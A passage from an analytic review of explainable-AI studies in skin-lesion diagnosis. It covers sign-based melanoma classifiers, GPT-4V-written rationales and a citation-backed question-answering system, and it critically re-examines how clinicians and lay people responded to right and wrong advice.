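For the first of these studies, Chanda and colleagues drew up a list of ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus. Several of them come in pairs:

| Suggests melanoma | Suggests a nevus |
|---|---|
| Finger-like projections or radial lines around part of the edge | The same around the whole edge |
| Blood vessels of several shapes | Blood vessels of one shape |
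| On palms and soles, parallel lines on the skin ridges | On palms and soles, parallel lines in the furrows |
| Black dots or globules near the edge | Only one pattern and one colour |

The 14 dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew each lesion's diagnosis. They chose the signs that explained it and outlined them on the image. One dermatologist labelled every image and the others labelled between 200 and 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. A sign counted as present if any annotator had chosen it.

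Telling the annotators the diagnosis prevented them from explaining a wrong diagnosis. But a dermatologist who knows a lesion is a melanoma will look for signs of melanoma, and may accept doubtful ones. A network trained on such labels might predict a sign partly because the lesion as a whole resembles a melanoma.

During training, the network had to get both the signs and their locations right. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. Chanda and colleagues combined two losses:

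L = λ_C L_C + λ_A L_A, with λ_C = 1 and λ_A = 10

L_C is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises wrong answers about whether a sign is present. If a sign is present and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the network gives it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

L_A penalises looking in the wrong place. For image i and sign c, A_ic is the network's Grad-CAM heat map and H_ic is the region that the dermatologists outlined. With N images and C signs:

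L_A = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1/C) Σ_c 2A_ic H_ic / (A_ic + H_ic)]

The fraction measures how much the heat map overlaps the dermatologists' outline. Suppose that, for a single image and a single sign, the dermatologists outlined 100 grid cells and the heat map covers 50 cells, all inside the outline. The overlap is 2 × 50 / (50 + 100), or 0.67, so L_A is 0.33. A heat map entirely outside the outline would give an L_A of 1. If L_C is 0.4, the combined loss is 0.4 + 10 × 0.33 = 3.7 in the first case and 10.4 in the second.

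The finished network gives each sign a score. Chanda and colleagues required two melanoma signs for a melanoma diagnosis because this rule best balanced sensitivity and specificity. The rule also resembles the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use, which at its usual threshold requires at least two melanoma criteria.

The model's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier with the same basic design, so naming the signs didn't make it noticeably less accurate. Its heat maps were also more concentrated on the lesion. On average, they were 35.9 times as bright inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary classifier.

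Chanda and colleagues also pasted pictures of rulers onto the test images. The sign-based model's scores changed less than the ordinary classifier's, by 0.001 compared with 0.006 for one ruler and 0.018 compared with 0.032 for another. The comparison slightly favours the sign-based model because its figure is an average over all the signs, and averaging could hide a large change in one sign's score.

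Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that a model limited to the signs dermatologists already use can't exploit patterns they have overlooked, like the sun damage around actinic keratoses.

### What the clinician sees

The two dermatologists who helped design the display objected to ordinary heat maps because the colours hid the lesion, so they had to keep switching between the coloured image and the plain one. Chanda and colleagues instead drew a white outline around the areas with the highest fifth of heat-map values for each sign. They also tried darkening everything outside the outline, but the dermatologists said this made it harder to judge the rest of the lesion.

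The software names the signs in a line of text, which says there is "strong evidence" for a sign if its score is above 0.7 after temperature scaling and "some evidence" if the score is lower. It outlines only the signs with strong evidence, or the highest-scoring sign if none has strong evidence.

The outlines still come from Grad-CAM. A simple rule derives the diagnosis from the detected signs, but the network detects each sign as opaquely as an ordinary classifier detects a melanoma. A dermatologist can see which signs produced the diagnosis, but not what in the outlined area led the network to detect a sign.

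### Refuting a wrong melanoma prediction

Suppose the software labels a patient's harmless nevus a melanoma. The text lists strong evidence of black dots near the edge and some evidence of thick branched lines, and an outline marks the dots. The dermatologist looks inside the outline and finds that the dots are the stubs of shaved hairs. She agrees about the branched lines. That leaves one sign of melanoma, but the rule requires two, so what she sees on the skin doesn't support the model's diagnosis.

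A dermatologist who refutes the model's reason still has to decide what the lesion is, because a wrong reason doesn't prove that the lesion is harmless. But she has much better grounds for doubting the model than a heat map would give her.

Other wrong melanoma predictions are harder to refute because some nevi have thick branched lines and black dots. An explanation that named these signs would be accurate even though the diagnosis was wrong, and a dermatologist who checked both signs would become more confident in that diagnosis.

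Missed melanomas are even harder to catch. All but one of the nevus signs on the list imply that distinct melanoma signs are absent. To refute such an explanation, the dermatologist has to find the sign that the model missed, and the outline won't show her where it is. The exception is "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, so it became the model's most common explanation for a benign prediction. Because a real melanoma also looks like a melanoma, this explanation is nearly useless for catching one that the model missed.

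With some models, a clinician can also check whether a listed sign conflicts with the diagnosis. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* shows a misdiagnosed lesion for which the model's finding about symmetry doesn't fit its diagnosis. A clinician could notice this conflict without examining the lesion closely, but would still have to work out whether the sign or the diagnosis was wrong.

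### When doctors disagree about the signs

Before seeing any predictions, the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study listed the signs that explained their diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists using the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared signs divided by the combined length of the two lists. If one clinician lists grey patterns and black dots, and another lists black dots, white lines and thick branched lines, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4.

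The average overlap between the model's reasons and a clinician's was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment because the overlap between two clinicians was about the same, at 0.28. An overlap of 0.28 also means that clinicians mostly gave different reasons from one another. In both comparisons, the median was close to zero, so about half the pairs of lists had little or nothing in common. The model's reasons overlapped more with the clinicians' when both diagnosed a melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23).

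This weakens the test in the invented example. If a dermatologist doesn't see a sign that the model lists, the model may be wrong, or the difference may be like one she would have with a colleague. Agreement would probably be higher if the clinicians had been asked whether a particular sign was present, since someone who sees four signs may list only the two that seem most important. But a display like this works as a check only if dermatologists can reliably tell when a named sign is missing.

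The labels may also be less reliable for some patients. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, examined SkinCon, a widely used collection of skin disease images with labelled signs. They found that, among images of the same disease, annotators marked redness much less often on dark skin than on light skin (odds ratio 0.17). At that ratio, if annotators marked redness on half of the images of light skin, they would mark it on about 15% of the images of dark skin. Annotators marked both darkened skin (odds ratio 6.2) and lightened skin (odds ratio 4.5) more often on dark skin.

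Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so some of SkinCon's annotators may have missed it. A model that Li and colleagues trained on SkinCon's labels also marked redness less often on dark skin in new images. If a doctor overlooks redness on dark skin too, such a model would tend to reinforce the mistake. SkinCon covers skin disease in general, so the size of the effect for signs of melanoma is unknown.

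### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

Chanda and colleagues tested their display on 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one specialist nurse. Each clinician diagnosed 14 lesions in three rounds, first without help, then with the model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and its explanation. Half the lesions were melanomas, and one lesion appeared twice in each round. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and nobody told the clinicians that the lesions were the same. In the second and third rounds, the clinicians also knew the model's sensitivity and specificity.

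For each lesion, participants chose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)". The study included the second option because doctors often remove a nevus to be safe. The preprint by Chanda and colleagues reports results for both the diagnosis and the decision to remove the lesion.

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
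| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi diagnosed as nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinician would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi the clinician would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

The prediction alone raised balanced accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points (P = 0.34), a difference that chance could easily produce. Between the second and third rounds, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. In a post about the study, Chanda and colleagues write that they were surprised not to find an improvement.

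With the explanation, clinicians correctly diagnosed more melanomas but also mistook more nevi for melanoma, so they seem to have become slightly more inclined to diagnose melanoma rather than better at telling the two apart. Their removal decisions changed even less. They would have removed almost the same share of melanomas as with the prediction alone, and about three more nevi in every hundred.

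The most important result for catching errors is how often clinicians agreed with the model when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues found that this rose from 63.0% with the prediction alone to 67.9% with the explanation. The average difference was 4.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). The increase could be due to chance. Explanations were meant to reduce this agreement, but the interval suggests that any reduction was at most about one point.

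Overall agreement with the model also rose significantly, from 77.1% to 79.5% (a statistically significant increase). If the model was right on 81% of the lesions, as it was in its accuracy test, agreement with its correct predictions must have risen from roughly 80% to 82%. Clinicians therefore agreed with the model slightly more often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose slightly because correct predictions were about four times as common as wrong ones.

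These agreement figures include clinicians who had already made the same mistake in the first round, so they don't measure resistance to wrong advice. The first-round answers could be used to count separately the clinicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis, but the published comparison combines the two groups. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed the same data to test a different way of using the model.

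### Confidence, trust and uncertainty

Clinicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.66 without help to 7.52 with the prediction and 7.78 with the explanation. Trust in the model's decisions, on the same scale, rose from 6.72 with the prediction to 6.96 with the explanation.

The article reports that the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but the average ratings rose by only about 3.5% each, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The most likely reason for the gap is that the researchers calculated a percentage change for every reading and then averaged those changes. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average rating is unchanged, but the average percentage change is (100% − 50%) / 2, or +25%.

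The averages combine right and wrong diagnoses, and accuracy barely changed between these two rounds, so clinicians may also have become more confident in their wrong diagnoses.

Trust depended far more on whether the clinician shared the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Chanda and colleagues also tested whether trust was higher when the model's reasons matched the clinician's own. The correlation was 0.23 for lesions that both had diagnosed as melanoma, and −0.10 for nevi. They suggest the negative result may reflect the "melanoma simulator" explanation, which many participants disagreed with.

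A match between the model's explanation and a dermatologist's own reasoning is a doubtful basis for trust. If both mistake a nevus for a melanoma because of the same thick lines, the explanation will match her reasoning, and only a different explanation would make her reconsider.

The wording about certainty was meant to help clinicians know when to be careful. The researchers counted a prediction as uncertain if the model did not have strong evidence for any of its signs, which was the case in 496 of the 1,714 readings. Average trust was 6.96 for uncertain predictions and 6.95 for certain ones, so the wording apparently did not affect trust.

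| Round | Trust: certain, uncertain | Clinician's confidence: certain, uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (certainty not shown) | 6.74, 6.67 | 7.54, 7.47 |
| With explanation (certainty shown) | 6.95, 6.96 | 7.82, 7.69 |

Clinicians were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the model's prediction was certain. The difference was statistically significant only in the round that displayed the model's certainty, and Chanda and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' confidence was correlated with the model's. But on a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.13 points in that round and 0.07 in the round before. Certain predictions may have come with easier lesions, which would produce a difference in both rounds, so displaying the certainty may have added only about 0.06 points.

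One possible reason is that "some evidence" is a mild phrase. It describes a single sign, and the clinician has to infer from the lack of stronger wording that the whole diagnosis is uncertain. Even strong evidence of one sign doesn't make a melanoma diagnosis secure, because the second sign may be weak. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study saw a numerical confidence score from the model and made some use of it, although they still followed many low-confidence mistakes.

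### Who gained from the explanations

Clinicians who used dermoscopy more intensively tended to gain more accuracy from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.20, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained the most. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's prediction, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

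Experts would plausibly gain more, because users can check a named sign only if they can recognise it. A beginner who can't tell whether lines are thick and branched has to accept the explanation without checking it or be confused by it. But the most experienced group had only 15 members and the least experienced had seven, and Chanda and colleagues say they had too few of the most experienced users for a sound conclusion.

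### What the three rounds can't separate

The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so anything else that changed between November and December 2022 could have affected the comparison. By then they were reading the lesions for the third time and had spent longer with the tool. Because there was no control group, the five-point rise in agreement with wrong predictions might have come from growing familiarity with the model. Familiarity might instead have hidden some benefit of the explanations.

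The third round also introduced four things at once: the named signs, the outlines, the wording about certainty and a video on how to interpret them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of each. If the outlines helped dermatologists and the list of signs confused them, for example, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Each clinician saw only about 2.7 mistakes, but the study split the clinicians into 14 groups and showed each group different lesions. The 196 lesions should have included roughly 37 different mistakes, so one unusually obvious or deceptive mistake couldn't dominate the result. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

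### Following dermatologists' eyes

The team's next study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that accuracy improved. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, eight melanomas and eight nevi, with a prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with an explanation. A webcam tracked the eyes of 51 of them, and the other 25 used a dedicated eye-tracking device.

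| Group | Prediction | Prediction and explanation | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| All (76) | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

The figures are balanced accuracies. The overall gain of 2.8 points amounts to about one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

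The original model could learn only from images with labelled signs, so the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis and trained it on images without those labels as well. Balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images like those in the training set but 76.9% on images from a clinic they had kept out of training, which makes the error rate at that clinic about 1.7 times as high.

This change weakens the link between the signs and the diagnosis. The 2024 model based its diagnosis on a count of signs, so ruling out one sign could change the diagnosis. The new model outputs the diagnosis and the signs separately. The preprint's example attributes a melanoma prediction to finger-like projections or radial lines around part of the lesion's edge. If a dermatologist finds neither, she knows that the model misread the lesion, but its diagnosis may have depended on something else.

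The display also showed only the highest-scoring sign, whereas the earlier one had included weaker signs. The researchers note that this makes the displayed sign more likely to be correct. But the weakest sign on a list is the most likely to be absent from the lesion, so leaving it out could also remove the easiest way to spot a wrong prediction.

The eye trackers recorded fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Dermatologists made more of them when their diagnosis differed from the model's.

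| | Same diagnosis as the model | Different diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

The researchers interpret the extra fixations as a sign of greater mental effort when dermatologists disagree with the model. Dermatologists do seem to look more closely in these cases, with or without an explanation. The lesions on which they disagreed with the model may also have been more difficult to diagnose. In either case, dermatologists give less scrutiny to mistakes they share with the model, because they see no disagreement.

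The study only weakly supports a report by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a health-industry site in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, that the explanations reduced effort in difficult cases. Fixations rose overall when explanations appeared, probably because there was more to look at. In the combined data, dermatologists made slightly more fixations on harder lesions with the prediction alone (a correlation of 0.14) but not with the explanation (0.01). With the more precise device, however, the correlation was 0.11 without explanations and 0.13 with them. Even in the combined data, the weaker correlation could mean that dermatologists looked longer at the easy lesions, rather than less at the hard ones.

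### Whether the dermatologists caught more errors

The published study has one sentence on wrong predictions, and it reports no significant difference between the two rounds. That sentence ends a passage about fixations, so it may refer to where dermatologists looked rather than what they diagnosed.

The other published figures allow rough counts for the 25 dermatologists with the dedicated device, who made 400 diagnoses in each round. With explanations, they got about nine more diagnoses right and matched the model's prediction 13 more times. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, they must have matched about 11 more correct predictions and two more wrong ones. This group's gain came from following correct predictions more often, with no sign that they rejected more wrong ones.

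The webcam group may have been different. In the 353 readings with fixation data, the number that matched the model's prediction rose only from 302 to 303. If accuracy in those readings rose by 3.2 points, as it did in the whole group, the dermatologists must have agreed with about six more of the model's correct predictions and five fewer of its wrong ones, which is the kind of improvement explanations are supposed to bring. But these readings are fewer than half of the group's total, and accuracy in them may have changed by a different amount.

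The study had little chance of settling whether these explanations help dermatologists catch the model's errors. It used 48 lesions in three sets of 16, and a model that is 86.5% accurate would misdiagnose only six or seven of them. The study also had no round in which dermatologists diagnosed lesions without help, so nobody knows which of them had the right diagnosis before they saw a wrong prediction.

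### Why only one study found a gain

The researchers offer three reasons for the difference in accuracy. In the earlier study, clinicians also had to rate their confidence and trust for every lesion, which may have distracted them. The later model was more accurate. It also showed one sign instead of several, which was probably easier to take in.

All three are plausible, but there may be no difference to explain. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and the P values imply a standard error of about one point for each. The 1.9-point gap between them therefore has a margin of error of nearly three points. Only one result is statistically significant, but both are compatible with the same underlying gain of perhaps one or two points.

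Neither study had a control group that read the lesions again without an explanation, so some of that gain could come from repetition. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though it comes from radiology. They acknowledge that a gain could also have come from doctors being more careful in one round than the other.

The studies also disagree about experience. The later one found no correlation (−0.08) between experience and the benefit of explanations. It measured years of work as a dermatologist, whereas the earlier study measured how clinicians used dermoscopy. A dermatologist can practise for 20 years while rarely using a dermatoscope, so the later result doesn't rule out an advantage for people who know the signs well.

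### What expert ratings measure

Many developers evaluate feature-based explanations by asking a few experts for their opinions. In *VL-MedGuide* (2025), three board-certified dermatologists saw lesion images, each with a predicted diagnosis and a rationale based on detected signs, and rated the rationales highly for clarity, completeness and trust. For *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists reviewed one report on the system and five on individual lesions. They considered the measurements of asymmetry, border and colour clinically relevant and thought the system could increase clinicians' trust.

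Such reviews can reveal that an explanation uses the wrong vocabulary or hides the lesion, as the two dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues found with heat maps. But they can't show whether the explanation helps anyone catch an error. Five reports from a model that is 80% accurate would contain about one mistake. If the mistaken report clearly and completely described a nevus as a melanoma, high trust ratings would be a bad result.

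In a larger survey, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians, not specifically dermatologists, about several kinds of explanation. A box drawn around the relevant area with a written report got the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability, and 88% of the physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. When the survey included false diagnoses, 50% of the participants trusted them across all the types of explanation tested.

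## Written explanations and citations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any diagnosis, including a wrong one, whereas systems that name dermoscopic signs can describe only the signs they have detected.

### Reasons written to fit a prediction

Xu and colleagues produced their written explanations in three steps:

1. An image classifier chooses a diagnosis for the photograph.
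2. The software inserts that diagnosis into a fixed request and sends it, with the photograph, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images.
3. GPT-4V returns a short list of reasons, which the user sees with the diagnosis.

To write explanations for lay readers, GPT-4V was given the diagnosis as settled and told to explain it using the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. It was told to list only the criteria it was certain of, skip any without visual evidence, write nothing except reasons, and not decline. It was not asked whether the diagnosis was right, and the request left no room for evidence against it.

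GPT-4V received only the photograph and the diagnosis, so it had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer. Its reasons describe features that fit the diagnosis, but the classifier may have relied on something else, such as ink beside the lesion. Grad-CAM also explains a diagnosis after it is made, but it computes its map from the classifier's activations and gradients. If a dermatologist rules out one of GPT-4V's reasons, that shows only that GPT-4V made a mistake, because the classifier chose its diagnosis before GPT-4V wrote the reasons.

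One lesion in the study was a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with irregular features that can make it look like a melanoma. The classifier labelled it a melanoma. GPT-4V then generated an explanation supporting that diagnosis, with points about symmetry, colour and border, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues describe the explanation as misleading but plausible to someone without medical training.

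The remark about shape may well have been accurate, since dysplastic nevi are often asymmetrical. It is misleading because it presents asymmetry as evidence for melanoma alone, when the two kinds of lesion share that feature. If the classifier had chosen "nevus", the same procedure would presumably have listed the lesion's more reassuring features.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs, according to Xu and colleagues, and more often cited ambiguous criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist who checked each sentence against the photograph might therefore find little that was plainly false, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

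Suppose a model gets 80 lesions right and 20 wrong, and a dermatologist finds the written reasons convincing for 72 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Of the 88 predictions with convincing reasons, 72 (82%) are right. She already knew that 80% of all the predictions were right, so the reasons barely help her tell right predictions from wrong ones. They would help her more if the language model often failed to write a convincing defence of a wrong diagnosis, but asking it to defend the diagnosis makes such failures less likely.

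### Four displays and three groups of readers

Xu and colleagues compared written reasons with three other displays. One showed only the prediction and the model's confidence, another added a Grad-CAM heat map, and the third added three past cases with the same label as the prediction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one display for 12 photographs. Participants answered twice for each photograph. Some answered unaided before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first tended to make people more deferential.

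In the first experiment, 623 lay people took a short lesson on the ABCDE rule and then sorted ordinary photographs into melanomas and nevi. The pool was split evenly between melanomas and nevi, and half of its photographs showed dark skin. Every participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, an accuracy close to the classifier's real balanced accuracy of 85%.

The second experiment had 153 primary care physicians and, for comparison, 320 medical students. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose photographs so that about 79% of the model's predictions would be right. On its full test set, the model's balanced accuracy for those four diseases was 48%, so the predictions the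 physicians saw were much more reliable than the same model's would have been in practice.

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness, but the study did not test how dermatologists themselves would respond to the advice.

### Lay people followed written reasons more, right or wrong

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with all four displays combined. The table shows the change in accuracy with each display, in percentage points.

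| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced the highest overall accuracy because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a weaker model, the two displays would give equal average accuracy when the model was right about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose written reasons for almost any useful model, even though they made wrong predictions more harmful.

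The losses look larger than the gains partly because people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If lay people were initially right on about 70% of the photographs that the model misjudged, they gave up roughly three in ten of those right answers when the prediction came with written reasons and two in ten when they saw the prediction alone.

The evidence for a difference between these two displays is moderate. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and gender, accuracy under wrong advice was 6.2 points lower with written reasons (95% interval, 13.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Written reasons more clearly widened the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice, by 11.3 points (P = 0.032), but this result would miss the usual significance threshold after a strict correction for comparing three kinds of explanation with the prediction alone.

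The advice helped lay people mainly by reducing false alarms on nevi. Across the displays, their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi but by only 0.5 on melanomas, an increase that chance could easily explain.

Good ratings from dermatologists did little to protect people from misleading explanations. When the model was wrong but its explanation was rated well, people given written reasons did 12 points worse than people given heat maps. With poorly rated explanations, the difference was only 4.6 points and could have been due to chance. Written reasons can describe a lesion accurately and informatively but support the wrong diagnosis, and those may be the most likely to mislead. When the model was right, though, even poorly rated written reasons helped people more than poorly rated heat maps or similar cases did.

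Average confidence rose by about two points whether people saw written reasons or the prediction alone. But when the model was wrong, written reasons made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade people because they take little effort to use. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar cases, whereas a paragraph about an irregular border already connects the image to the conclusion. Naming a feature may also change what a person sees in an ambiguous photograph. Lay people had just learned the ABCDE rule in a lesson, and GPT-4V wrote its reasons in the same terms, which probably made those reasons more persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

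### Primary care physicians had little to lose

The physicians found the task very hard. Without help, their leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1%. All four displays helped them considerably. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Display | Leading diagnosis | Any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
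| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

When the model was wrong, the accuracy of the physicians' leading diagnosis changed by only 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice by relying on their own training.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. If physicians were right 11.5% of the time on these photographs, giving up every right answer would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points. Lay people's accuracy could have fallen by about 70 points. If the researchers divided the physicians evenly, about 19 per display gave an unaided answer first, and each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. That makes roughly 48 decisions per display, of which only five or six would have started with a right answer.

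Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether one display worked better than another. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw written reasons did 2.8 points better than those who saw the prediction alone, but the 95% interval ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. Written reasons could have eliminated most of these physicians' few right answers without the study detecting it.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice, because a physician who replaces her wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times. Primary care physicians sometimes did this in the study by Groh and colleagues.

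The preprint's supplement reports a "strong, significant negative effect" of wrong advice, amounting to 34.9 points. This figure compares the change under wrong advice with the gain under right advice, so most of it is the help physicians didn't get when the model was wrong. They may still have lost almost nothing, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict the claim of resilience.

Physicians and medical students did the same task, so a difference in tasks can't explain the difference in their results. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they got no answers right on the photographs that the model got wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (P = 0.037).

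But someone who doesn't know the diagnosis also counts as deferential by this definition. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of two or three such photographs wrong about three-quarters of the time. Students might therefore have looked more deferential because they knew less. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants started with lower accuracy (65.8% compared with 72.5% among lay people), since less accurate people are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they defer.

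Written reasons had one apparent advantage for physicians, whose confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they saw the reasons (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues think that physicians were wary of the text and so considered their answers more carefully. However, the correlation seems to be across physicians, so it suggests that more confident physicians were more accurate, not that a given physician became less confident when the model was wrong.

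### Which display served physicians best

Xu and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Two university summaries of the published version give different impressions of how written explanations affected physicians.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, emphasises that physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that written reasons raised their accuracy least.

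These accounts are compatible because an explanation can do no visible harm when the model is wrong and still be less useful overall than no explanation. The preprint's figures also suggest that written reasons may help less than the prediction alone, but they don't establish a ranking. For the leading diagnosis, the gain with written reasons was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, with a 95% interval from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. When any of the three diagnoses could count as correct, the gain was largest with heat maps. The safest reading is that every display helped physicians, but the preprint doesn't show that written reasons made them more accurate than the prediction alone did.

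The two versions also differ on experience. Columbia DBMI says that physicians' resilience increased directly with clinical experience. In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience deferred less often than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years showed no clear difference.

Dermatologists would probably recognise that a dysplastic nevus can be asymmetrical and give that reason little weight. They would also start with many more right answers than the primary care physicians did, so persuasive rationales for wrong diagnoses could lead them to abandon more correct answers. The primary care physicians were right about one time in nine, so their results can't show which effect would be larger among dermatologists.

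### Answers with citations

One possible remedy is to make the language model cite sources that a doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with CORA, a system that searches a library before answering questions. For their reader study, the library held 72 European clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook.

One language model plans the search, retrieves the 50 closest passages and checks whether they contain enough information. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all. Another program ranks the passages and sends the ten best to a second language model, Llama-4 Scout, which must base its answer on them and list the ones it used.

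Unlike GPT-4V in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout chose the answer itself. But the sources it listed may not support that answer, because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The 46 participants, three of them still in specialist training, were dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 text-only multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The software highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook's reputation wouldn't influence the physicians' judgments.

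The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right in 87.5% of the readings, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had always copied its answer.

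No group saw Llama-4 Scout's answers without the sources, so some or all of the improvement might have happened without citations. On a larger set of questions, searching the library raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the model could answer most of them unaided.

The citations were probably also better than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers drew their questions from the 45% of the original set for which the software had classified the retrieved passages as sufficient.

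### When a wrong answer seemed well supported

Overall, the physicians adopted 64.3% of the correct advice and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice. These rates differed depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
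| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer 15 times out of 23 when a wrong answer seemed to have support, and 2 times out of 25 when it didn't. Even with such small numbers, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The exact rates are much less certain, and the 95% interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. In disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 67% of the time when none did. But 23 wrong answers also looked well supported, and physicians accepted most of them.

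The physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong when the cited passages did not seem to support CORA's answer. They then switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 8% where it was wrong, a gap of 26 points. When the passages did seem to support the answer, the rates were 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points.

The physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They failed to adopt 61 correct answers from CORA and replaced 17 of their own correct answers with wrong ones. In more than half of those 61 cases, the physician found no supportive citation, even though CORA was right in two-thirds of such disagreements. Greater suspicion alone could therefore lower accuracy, as with the dermatologists Maron and colleagues studied. It might still be worthwhile if CORA's wrong answers concerned more dangerous decisions, but exam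 scores don't measure that.

### Did the citations persuade the physicians?

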